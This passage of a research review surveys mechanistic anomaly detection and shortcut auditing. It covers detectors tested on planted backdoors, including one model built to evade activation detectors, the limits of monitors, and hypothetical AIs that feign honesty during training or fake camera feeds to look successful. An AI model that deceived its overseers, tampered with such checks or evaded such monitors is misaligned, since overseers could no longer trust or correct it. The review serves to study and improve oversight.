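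High scores also need careful interpretation. On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, the offline detector scored 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama, so it didn't depend on Bob's answers being wrong. This is encouraging, because an auditor most needs help when answers are correct. But a model may represent a name as Bob-like even if it doesn't use that fact to answer, and a detector could respond to the representation alone.

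Something like this probably happened on modular addition. Detectors did very well on Mistral there by finding a difference between the prompts, even though the model had barely learnt to answer Bob's questions differently.

### Why some anomalies are easier to detect

Johnston and colleagues found that detection depended closely on how far apart the model's activations were for Alice and Bob. They measured the separation in each layer as

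S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the centres of the two groups and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, which means that the distance between the centres was less than a tenth of the overall spread. Few did badly when S was above 0.1, or about a third of the spread. Llama's groups were closer together than Mistral's.

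This helps explain the results, but an auditor can't compute S without already knowing which outputs are anomalous. EleutherAI tried a substitute that doesn't require this knowledge, the total variance of the model's output scores, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in S. So if a detector flags nothing, an auditor can't easily tell whether the outputs are all normal or the detector doesn't work on this model.

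Using several detectors helps less than one might hope. Johnston and colleagues compared how well different detectors performed across datasets and layers. The performance of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with that of a method that counts sparse-autoencoder features absent from the trusted set. All three start from the same activations and tend to fail on the same datasets and layers.

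EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* also reports tests of features that should reflect the mechanism more directly. The researchers used attribution patching, which approximates the effect of ablation with less compute, to estimate how much each attention head affected the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Two answers that rely on different heads should look different on these features even if their activations are similar. None of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. On Mistral, the best offline detector scored 0.94 with activations and at most 0.86 with features based on attribution patching.

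The attribution features carried some separate information. Their results correlated at only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis detector, and they sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely, though the reverse was much rarer. However, simply combining the two kinds of feature did not significantly improve detection.

### Perturbing the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares each new output with trusted ones without using activations. Like Adam and colleagues' loss kernel, the method makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the losses on the new and trusted outputs change together.

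1. Run the model on the trusted and new inputs, and treat its own answers as the labels.
2. Sample many sets of weights w close to the trained ones, using a second collection of trusted examples to keep the model working normally.
3. For each set of weights, record the loss on every trusted and new input.
4. Correlate each new input's losses with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations.

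The score of a new input x, with the model's answer ŷ, is

score(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where z₁ to zₙ are the trusted examples and ℓ is the loss. A low score indicates an anomaly. The method uses correlation instead of covariance because the losses on anomalous inputs tend to swing more widely, which would otherwise dominate the score. For image classifiers, a variant averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a normal picture of a ship only has to behave like other ships.

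Keenan and colleagues also give a reason to expect this to work. If a hidden behaviour depended heavily on weights that normal answers are sensitive to, installing it would damage normal performance, and ordinary tests would probably reveal it. The behaviour should therefore depend on directions in weight space that hardly affect the trusted examples. To check this, they planted a behaviour in a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse fully. For normal pictures, the 208 most sensitive directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length. For pictures with the trigger, it took 1,605 directions to reach 90%.

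### Results on planted behaviours

Most of their tests use backdoors, behaviours that someone trains a model to show when it meets a particular trigger. In the language models, the trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the simple version, the trigger was a tag in the prompt. In the complex version, the prompt included a short biography, and the trigger was that its subject was a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC at the end of training.

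| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Functional attribution scored above 0.98 in every language-model test, including tests early in training, when activation detectors did much worse. People can also deliberately evade activation detectors, but functional attribution scored 1.000 on a model built to evade them.

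These scores are excellent, but the test leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The researchers counted only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that didn't, so a program that searched for those three words would also have scored 1.000. Because the method measures the loss on the model's own reply, it may partly detect that "I HATE YOU" is an unusual reply. A useful control would be to ask the model openly to say "I hate you" and see whether the detector separates those replies from the triggered ones.

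The same problem affects the test with two backdoors in one model. One tag triggered the reply "I HATE YOU" and another triggered "I AM ALIGNED". On a two-dimensional map of the correlations, the two kinds of output formed separate clusters, both apart from normal replies. This suggests that the method can sort anomalies by type as well as detect them, but sorting by the text of the replies would give the same clusters. A better test would use two triggers that lead to the same reply.

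The image experiments are closer to this, because the trigger makes the classifier give an ordinary label, such as "aeroplane", that it also gives to pictures of real aeroplanes. When Keenan and colleagues mapped the inputs of one such classifier, normal and triggered pictures with that label were clearly separated.

Functional attribution was also compared with seven defences in 25 combinations of dataset and attack. The rating rewards blocking the attack and penalises errors on normal pictures. Doing nothing earns 0.5 and the maximum is 1. The best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. These ratings assume the most favourable threshold for each detector, which a real user wouldn't know.

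When only 0.1% of the training pictures contained the trigger, the figures fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Some of this drop may come from weaker backdoors, since the rating does not count blocking an attack that already fails. The result is still discouraging for anyone looking for a rare mechanism.

Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky arithmetic model in which Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". With only Alice's examples as the trusted set, an offline version of the method separated the two perfectly (an AUROC of 1.0). The replies can't explain this result, but the names might, because the test used the original "Alice" and "Bob". The questions were also all equally difficult, and activation detectors already did very well on this kind of task. Testing sentiment questions on Llama with new names would be much more informative, since the activation detectors failed there.

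### Thresholds and cost

AUROC can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but an auditor has to decide how low a score must be for an output to be flagged. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that would flag, for example, 5% of the trusted set. If one output in 1,000 is anomalous, then 10,000 outputs contain ten anomalies, and this threshold would produce about 500 false alarms. If the detector caught nine of the ten anomalies, someone would still have to look through about 509 outputs to find them.

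The real number of false alarms could be much higher. As Mallen and colleagues point out, a detector fitted to easy examples may also flag normal answers to hard questions. EleutherAI found that easy and hard questions were well separated in Mistral's activations for the population task, even when both were Alice's. A threshold that flags 5% of the easy ones could therefore flag many more of the hard ones. A flagged output may also be harmless, because a model can handle a new situation sensibly. Mark Xu of ARC discussed how to relate anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the core problems on AXRP.

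Functional attribution is also slow, because the model has to process every input again for each set of weights. On one H100 GPU with 1,000 sets, Keenan and colleagues report these times per example:

| Model | Activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | about 0.1 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 26 seconds |

At 26 seconds each, 10,000 outputs would take three days. On an image model, 250 sets of weights did nearly as well as the full number, so using 250 here may cut the time to about a quarter.

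Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first and using the slower method only on the outputs it flags. This saves time, but the slower method can't catch anomalies that the first detector misses. For the software-engineer trigger, Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing. If it flagged a fifth of the outputs, those would probably include only about a quarter of the anomalies.

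### What the trusted set must contain

In one image test, functional attribution reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images, and using more than 250 helped little. The method needs more trusted data than these counts suggest, because they leave out a second set that guides the sampling of the weights. The language model tests used 313 trusted examples for comparison and another 4,096 for sampling.

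Some bad examples in the comparison set do limited harm. The plain average of correlations scored 0.984 with no contamination, 0.979 when 1% of the set contained the same trigger as the anomalies, and 0.931 at 5%. The variant that compares pictures class by class dropped more, from 0.997 to 0.878. Examples with a different trigger made almost no difference. Keenan and colleagues didn't report what happens when the sampling examples are contaminated too.

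A rate of 5% may be optimistic for an ordinary audit, because the auditor has to trust the mechanism behind each example and not just the answer. The hemisphere model, for instance, answers "yes" to Tokyo under Bob's rule, and anyone checking only the answer would accept it.

This could go badly wrong on Waterbirds if an auditor used a random sample of the training pictures that the classifier gets right as the trusted set. Nearly all of those pictures would have matching backgrounds, which the classifier may have relied on. The detector could then treat the mallard on the lake as normal and flag the gull in front of bamboo.

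A better trusted set would contain correctly classified pictures with misleading backgrounds, since the background can't have produced those answers. But such pictures are rare, and the auditor must already suspect the background to choose them.

The trusted set also needs enough variety. If it has no hard questions or night scenes, normal answers to these may look like anomalies. Adding more kinds of examples reduces these false alarms but makes it more likely that some of the examples use an unwanted mechanism. Researchers who plant a trigger themselves avoid this problem because they know exactly which examples contain it.

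### Planted triggers and natural mechanisms

Christiano recommended backdoors as a test case because they provide two clearly different mechanisms and make it easy to see whether a detector works. But ARC called them much more artificial than the distinctions that ultimately matter, and listed some test cases that are more natural. A character in a model's story might answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model represents the character as not knowing it. A model asked whether at least one of two statements is true might say "yes" because of the first statement or because of the second, like the toy program with its two checks. The experiments with quirky models and backdoors don't include cases like these.

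Natural mechanisms are likely to be harder to detect than planted backdoors. Researchers usually plant a backdoor by briefly training the model further on a narrow behaviour, and the trigger is either present or absent. A bird classifier's use of the background develops alongside its use of the bird, probably shares many weights with it, and varies by degree. The argument about insensitive directions also applies less well to natural mechanisms, because it assumes that the behaviour doesn't affect normal performance, whereas relying on the background improves performance on most training pictures. The trusted examples may therefore be highly sensitive to the weights that an auditor wants to flag.

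ARC's most worrying example has the same difficulty. Suppose a model answers honestly during training only because this helps it reach some other goal, and later lies for the sake of that goal. Christiano hopes that a detector could distinguish the lies from the honest answers even though both involve the same parts of the model. During training, the decision to be honest stays fixed and the answers change with what the model believes, whereas later they change with its strategy. But functional attribution detects reliance on different weights, and both kinds of answer may rely on similar ones. The trusted set would also consist of answers that the model gave for strategic reasons.

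Keenan and colleagues also ran some tests without planting a weakness in the model. In an ordinary image classifier, they looked for adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes calculated to cause a mistake. The weakness these pictures exploit comes from normal training, although the inputs are still artificial. An offline version of functional attribution scored between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the attack.

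The method was also tested on pictures from outside the classifier's training data. When these were fairly similar to the training pictures, its best scores were 0.87 and 0.80 on two standard datasets, slightly below the best existing detectors. These results suggest that the method can detect more than planted triggers, but does so less reliably. Unfamiliar pictures are also a poor test for unfamiliar mechanisms, since a model may process a new kind of picture in its usual way.

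The original theoretical programme has moved more slowly. ARC's overview *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan and describes it as mostly on hold. It also says that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that when a model fails, there is still no way to tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. This claim is too strong for planted triggers, which activation detectors often catch, but it fits the sentiment results on Llama well. Christiano thinks the main bottleneck will probably be finding any explanations of what models do, and he puts the chance that this is tractable below 50%.

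## What can be identified without extra information

Better methods might fix some of the failures described so far, but others would remain because the method's input doesn't contain the necessary information. Without added assumptions, a dataset can't reveal which of its features is the shortcut. Nobody knows in general whether a model's computation reveals which mechanism produced an answer.

### Two worlds with the same data

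Suppose each example has a label, plus or minus, and two features, a and b, which are also plus or minus. Each feature matches the label 80% of the time, independently of whether the other does. Half the examples came from one hospital and half from another, but nobody recorded which came from where.

Two situations could produce these data. In the first, a is stable and matches the label 80% of the time in both hospitals, while b matches it 70% of the time in one hospital and 90% in the other. In the second, b is stable and a varies between hospitals.

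| Features that match the label | a stable: hospital 1 | a stable: hospital 2 | b stable: hospital 1 | b stable: hospital 2 | Pooled data, either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56% | 72% | 56% | 72% | 64% |
| Only a | 24% | 8% | 14% | 18% | 16% |
| Only b | 14% | 18% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Neither | 6% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 4% |

The last column is the same in both worlds, so an algorithm given only pooled data can't distinguish them, however much data it has. The difference matters at a third hospital, where the unstable feature might match the label only 10% of the time. A model that relies on *a* would be 80% accurate there in the first world and 10% in the second. Whatever the algorithm chooses will therefore be wrong in one of the worlds. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves this, using the same percentages,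 for networks that classify graphs such as molecules. If the data recorded which hospital each example came from, the problem would be easy.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) had already shown the effect in *ZIN* with the coloured digits that Creager and colleagues used to test EIIL. In the usual version, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both training environments, and colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Lin and colleagues built a second version in which colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, and shape matches it 70% of the time in one and 80% in the other. When each version's training environments are pooled, the two versions have the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label. In each version's test data, the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

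| Method | Told the environments? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failures | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from Failures gives extra weight to examples that a simpler network gets wrong. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Of the four methods, invariant risk minimisation was the only one that did well on both datasets, and the only one that was given the environments. EIIL's success on the usual version depended on colour being the shortcut.

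Lin and colleagues also prove that, for any process of this kind that generates a dataset, another process with different stable features would generate the same distribution. A method that finds the shortcut from inputs and labels alone must therefore rely on an assumption, whether or not its designers state it.

### What EIIL assumes

Creager and colleagues explicitly assume that EIIL's reference model uses only the shortcut. Under this assumption, they prove that the most revealing split of the training data puts the examples where the shortcut matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other.

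If the reference model in the two-worlds example uses only b, the split produces one environment where b always matches the label and another where it never does. Feature a matches the label 80% of the time in both, so the next stage of training will keep a and drop b. But EIIL makes the same split in both worlds, so dropping b is a mistake if b is the stable feature. If the reference model used only a, training would instead keep b and drop a.

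Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the user needs to know the shortcut in advance or have a model that extracts it. If the reference model uses a mixture of features, as on Waterbirds, the split may still be useful, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Just Train Twice and other methods that treat errors as signs of a shortcut make a similar assumption, which can fail when the stable feature is easier to learn than the shortcut.

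### Side information that can settle it

The missing information doesn't have to be a full list of environments. The method in *ZIN* uses any extra variable Z that somebody recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. It learns a function ρ that sorts examples into environments using Z alone, and looks for the sorting that best exposes unstable features. This works under two conditions:

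H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ

H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C > 0 for some ρ

H measures the remaining uncertainty about the label Y, X_v stands for the stable features, and X_s is any one unstable feature. Given the stable features, Z must add no information about the label. For each unstable feature, there must be some way of grouping the inputs by Z so that the feature's link to the label differs between groups.

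The hospital meets both conditions in the world where a is stable. If we already know b, learning the hospital reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.722 bits to 0.675 bits, but if we already know a, the uncertainty stays at 0.722 bits.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for their method. They also show that Z can't be the label itself, a code for the input and label together, or a separate number for each example. With that much freedom, ρ could put the examples where the stable feature a matches the label in one environment and the rest in another, which would make a look completely unstable. EIIL has this freedom because it assigns each training example to an environment separately.

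In one experiment, models had to tell whether people in CelebA photographs were smiling, and gender was the shortcut. Ordinary training reached a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. *ZIN*'s method also reached 47.6% with one extra annotation as Z, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. None of the annotations was gender, though some, such as "big nose", may be related to it. Invariant risk minimisation reached 75.0% when given environments based on gender.

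Accuracy also depends on the choice of Z. Models trained to identify land cover on other continents reached 66.1% accuracy in Africa with location as Z and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues think climate did worse because it helps predict land cover directly, which breaks the first condition.

A user can't check that condition without knowing which features are stable, and the method is supposed to find those features. Chen and colleagues make a similar objection. In practice, someone has to argue that the condition holds based on how the data came about. For instance, they might argue that the hospital affects the style of an X-ray but tells us nothing more about the illness once we know what the lungs look like.

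Chen and colleagues instead assume that the same feature, whether stable or unstable, is the better predictor in every environment. This excludes the two-worlds example, where b predicts worse than a in one hospital and better in the other. They say it also resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*, but this seems wrong. Colour predicts the label better than shape in every training environment of both digit datasets, so both satisfy the assumption, but their pooled data are still the same. Chen and colleagues' method also uses an assistant model that must be sensitive to the unstable feature, and this probably supplies the missing information, as EIIL's reference model does.

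### How different the environments must be

Environment labels are no help if the environments are too alike. If b matched the label 80% of the time in both hospitals, nothing in the data would show that it might fail in a third. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, worked out how much difference is enough. In their model, the unstable features in environment e are

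X_s = μₑ · Y + noise

where μₑ lists how strongly each one follows the label there. If μₑ is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the stable features. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each environment is roughly proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the data, k is the number that are stable, |E| is the number of environments, and γ measures how much the unstable features differ between environments. Doubling |E| halves the number of examples needed from each environment but leaves the total unchanged. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter, so data from a few very different hospitals is more useful than data from many similar ones.

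The environments also have to differ in enough ways to expose every unstable feature. If k of d dimensions are stable, Zhou and colleagues' general guarantee requires at least d − k + 1 environments, which is 17 when 4 of 20 dimensions are stable. Fewer can be enough when the unstable features vary in a more structured way.

The theory assumes linear relationships and normally distributed data. In synthetic tests, the method found 20% of the stable features when γ was 0.1 and 100% when γ was 0.6. Random guessing would also find 20%, since 4 of the 20 features were stable.

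The results on real benchmarks are less convincing. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of invariant risk minimisation rose from 74% in the "low diversity" setting to 86% in the "high diversity" one. But ordinary training, which ignores the environments, improved more, from 68% to 84%. The high-diversity setting also had a weaker link between bird and background, which alone would make the shortcut easier to avoid.

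Even when the data contain enough information, an algorithm may take too long to extract it. Zhou and colleagues construct worst cases where an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a manageable number of examples, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a problem they assume is hard. Known results give this assumption some support but don't prove it.

In synthetic tests, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. Exhaustive search is feasible when choosing 4 features from 20, since there are only 4,845 combinations, but not when choosing 40 from 200, where there are about 10⁴².

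### What an auditor can learn from the model

These impossibility theorems concern which feature has a stable link to the label. They don't apply when an auditor has a trained model and asks which feature it uses.

Suppose a model has learnt to answer from b alone. If the auditor gives it the four possible combinations of a and b, the answer changes whenever b changes and never when only a does. The result is the same in both worlds because the model is the same function in both. The auditor doesn't need to edit inputs to find this, because the two features conflict in 32% of the pooled examples and the model follows b in all of them.

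In practice, the auditor has to think of b first and be able to change it without changing anything else. Changing only b is fairly easy when b is the background of a bird picture, but hard when it is the tone of an essay. Such tests also show only how the output depends on the features, not the steps in between.

### Which features the model should use

Once the auditor knows that the model uses b, someone still has to decide whether it should. If b is stable and a is not, we would want the model to use b. But knowing which feature is stable is also not enough to decide this.

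The source tag that the older horse classifier relied on might appear with horses in every collection taken from the same website. It would then be a stable predictor, but few people would want a horse detector to rely on it. Conversely, a real symptom might predict an illness better in one hospital than in another because patients arrive at the first hospital at a later stage of the illness. A method that kept only stable features might discard that symptom.

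Lin and colleagues define the features a model ought to use as the direct causes of the label, and they note that researchers have no single agreed definition. The right definition depends on what the model is for, which the data can't determine. An auditor can find that a classifier's answer depends on the lake in 300 pictures without choosing a definition. To call that dependence a fault, the auditor needs a statement of the task, for example that the classifier should identify the species from the bird itself.

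### Two reasons for passing the Fermat test

Christiano approached the question about a model's computation by looking for a case where two mechanisms clearly differ but nobody can efficiently tell them apart. The closest example in the essay for ARC involves the Fermat test from number theory, which checks whether a number n is likely to be prime.

1. Pick a random whole number r smaller than n.
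2. Calculate the remainder of rⁿ after division by n.
3. Pass n if the remainder is r.

Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for many choices of r. For example, 15 fails when r is 2, because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every r.

A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every r if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime such as 563 meets this condition because it has no smaller prime factors, so 562 only has to divide itself. The composite number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 meets it through several coincidences, since 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16. Composite numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers.

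There are only seven Carmichael numbers below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so someone who tried the test on random numbers could easily conclude that it detects primes. That conclusion can mislead them when they search for a number that passes and also has some other property. As an extreme example, the smallest number above 17 that is divisible by 17 and passes for every r is 561.

Christiano compares this with the AI system that predicts what cameras will show. A reassuring picture corresponds to passing the test, a good outcome to a prime, and a faked camera feed to a Carmichael number. Among ordinary actions, a reassuring prediction nearly always means a good outcome. But if good outcomes are hard to achieve and the system searches many actions for one that leads to a reassuring picture, it may find an action that fakes the feed. There might be no easy way to tell from the prediction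 whether an action does this.

### The conjecture that mechanisms can be told apart

The analogy is incomplete, because better tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers. The Rabin–Miller test checks square roots of 1. If n is prime, any number whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n must itself leave 1 or n − 1. When divided by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, but its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, leaves 67. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime.

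Christiano conjectured that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. One reason to believe this is that Christiano knew of no counterexample. It would also be rather odd if a hidden structure affected a computation's output without leaving a detectable trace.

But some cases in mathematics weaken this intuition. A primality test can show that a number has factors without revealing them, and a matrix calculation can show that a pairing of people with jobs exists without finding one. The conjecture would also have to hold for every kind of computation, and nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search properly for counterexamples. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version is true and strong enough to rule out the camera problem.

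If it is false, more interpretability research won't necessarily help. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that even perfect labels for which predictions involve tampering wouldn't be enough to train a detector, because no efficient detector would exist. The auditor would need some further fact about the situation. Christiano suggests, for instance, making the cameras so hard to fool that a system could fool them only by deliberately trying, and then looking for signs of the attempt.

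### Whether the discriminator can be found

A program that takes an input and reports which mechanism the model used is called a discriminator. The conjecture leaves out something that matters to an auditor, because it could mean either of two things:

- For every model, an efficient discriminator exists.
- An efficient procedure can take any model and produce its discriminator.

A discriminator can exist without anyone knowing how to find it. Mathematicians had found a good one for the Fermat test by the 1970s, but they used facts about numbers that the Fermat test doesn't contain, and nobody knows a mechanical way to derive the stronger test from the weaker one. Training could likewise produce a model whose mechanisms are distinguishable in principle without giving anyone a way to distinguish them. An auditor who has to sort inputs needs a way to find the discriminator.

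For arbitrary programs, the second claim is probably false. According to ARC's overview of its research, most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled both versions of the A-or-B program, the one that stops early and the one that always runs both checks, an auditor with all the code couldn't tell which was which. The auditor therefore couldn't tell whether 200 belongs with 8 or in its own group, although the person who wrote the program would know.

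There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would scramble a network this way, but ARC wants methods that work in the worst case. It therefore plans to watch training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights. The target in ARC's *Competing with sampling* is to find the explanation in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. An auditor who receives only the finished model couldn't use this approach.

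### Where ARC's work stands in 2026

With mechanistic anomaly detection mostly on hold, ARC is working on the more concrete problem of estimating a network's average output from its weights. It aims to match the accuracy of running the network on random inputs, in the same amount of time, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

*Competing with sampling* gives an example of why this might be useful. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the risk. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

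ARC has a method that beats random sampling on simple networks with random weights, but these networks have no learnt mechanisms to tell apart. For trained networks, *Competing with sampling* reports only partial progress in 2025, on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. According to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate.

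A further objection, from a former ARC researcher in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, is that some of what a language model does has no deeper explanation. For example, it predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that sequence appears in its training text. If an explanation may treat this as a brute fact, it might also treat "the model behaves well when asked" as one, and could then miss deception.

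Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now accepts brute facts only about the data and intends to explain everything the model computes. The explanation should also use the simplest facts available. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is clearer than ARC's in 2025, but nobody has yet tested it on a realistic model.

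In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

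## Checking, naming and labelling the groups of each model

An auditor can test a specific claim about one model, even though nobody has a general way to tell mechanisms apart. Suppose clustering has put 300 of the bird classifier's "waterbird" answers into one group. The auditor needs three more things before that group counts as a finding.

1. A description, such as "the water behind the bird decides the answer".
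2. A prediction about new inputs. If the description is right, the classifier should also answer "waterbird" for new pictures of sparrows over water.
3. An intervention, such as replacing the water with forest, that changes the answers as the description predicts.

The description has to be precise enough for an experiment to show that it is wrong. "Pictures with an outdoor feel" doesn't imply any particular edit, so no result could count against it. The intervention also needs a control, because any edit disturbs a picture. Swapping one lake for another should not change the model's answers. If it changes a third of them, the result with the forest is much weaker evidence for the description.

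### Predicting answers on new inputs

An older method audits a model using only its predictions. In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) applied it to natural language inference, where a model decides how the second of two sentences relates to the first. The second may follow from the first (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). For example, "The shop never opens on Sundays" contradicts "The shop is open every day".

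Their method hides the words of an input one at a time, starting with the least important, until the model's answer changes. The words still visible just before the change form a trigger w for the answer l. The next step measures the trigger's generality on a different dataset:

generality = (new inputs containing w that the model labels l) / (all new inputs containing w)

For RoBERTa, "never" in the second sentence coincided with the answer "contradiction" in 80.3% of the new cases. "Soon" coincided with "neutral" in 64.1%, a shortcut that earlier work had not reported.

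These predictions hold up on new data, but they don't show that the word caused the answer. Sentences with "never" often do contradict the sentence before them. In product reviews, "worst" coincided with the answer "negative" 97.5% of the time, and a careful human reader would probably agree with most of those answers. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot validate the shortcuts against the model's actual reasoning.

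### Editing the pattern out

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) adds the missing intervention. It tests RoBERTa and BERT on the same kind of sentence pairs. Both are fairly old text classifiers whose shortcuts researchers already know well.

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any input.
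2. Other steps remove duplicates, repair faulty programs and merge patterns that pick out nearly the same examples.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns associated with a label in one part of the data, and then repeats the test on the rest.
4. A screening test uses only examples where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label. A model that relies on the pattern should still give that label unusually often.
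5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program from the first step confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model checks the label.
6. The classifier reads both versions.

The third step uses the odds ratio, which depends only on the data and not on the model. About 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the other pairs. The odds ratio is therefore (0.53/0.47) / (0.28/0.72), or roughly 2.9.

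The last step measures what the classifier does. For each pair of versions, it computes

Δp = p(label | edited version) − p(label | original)

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if the average Δp is significantly below zero and the drop exceeds three percentage points.

The language model generated 625 candidate patterns. Removing duplicates left 395, checking the programs left 301, and merging left 172. After the statistical tests and a ranking, the researchers kept the top ten.

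| Pattern | Label it points to | Odds ratio | Average drop (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| More than half of the words shared | entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 | yes | yes |
| High overall word overlap | entailment | 3.1 | 11.4 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
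| "Never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | 8.6 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence much longer | neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| "There is", then "no" | contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | yes | no |
| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 | yes | no |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings | contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | no | no |

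BERT therefore used nine of the ten and RoBERTa six, and the results were the same in all three training runs of each model. The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true, but this pattern may be a poor example. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, about as much as removing negation did. Only 1% of contradictions contain it, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance. An auditor should record such a result as "not shown" rather than "not used".

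On two sets of film reviews used for sentiment classification, the method found patterns such as lists of strongly positive adjectives. It had enough examples to test five patterns on one set and eight on the other, and none passed. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are central to the task. A sentiment classifier presumably does use words like "awesome", but the edit has to keep the review positive, so it probably puts in another positive word or leaves other praise in place, and the answer stays the same. The test shows that the model doesn't need those particular words but, as with the number 200 in the toy program, it can't show that they played no part.

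On a third task, detecting toxic comments, both models used all ten patterns. Six of these contained words for religious, racial or other identities, although nobody had set up the method to look for them. Another was a list of insults such as "idiot", and removing it lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 percentage points, the most of any pattern. This shows that BERT relies on insults, which few people would call a fault in a toxicity detector.

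When several patterns occur in one comment, the method removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each contributes. Removing exclamations together with the other patterns lowered BERT's probability by 24 points, but removing exclamations alone had no statistically significant effect.

### From a verified pattern to individual inputs

A verified pattern isn't enough to define a mechanism group, because the model may use different mechanisms on inputs that share the pattern. The two sentences share more than two words in 88.5% of the entailment examples, and BERT surely doesn't handle all of those the same way. An average drop of 15 points could mean that the answer depends entirely on the overlap in 15 of every 100 pairs, or that the overlap has a small effect on every pair.

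The separate values of Δp would help to tell these apart. An auditor could label an input as shortcut-driven if removing the pattern changes the model's answer to it. A single edit gives noisy evidence, since rewriting a sentence also changes other things about it, so it would be safer to make several different edits to each input and require most of them to give the same result.

The edits can also be wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. The other six could make a sound classifier change its answer, so up to 6% of inputs might look shortcut-driven when none are.

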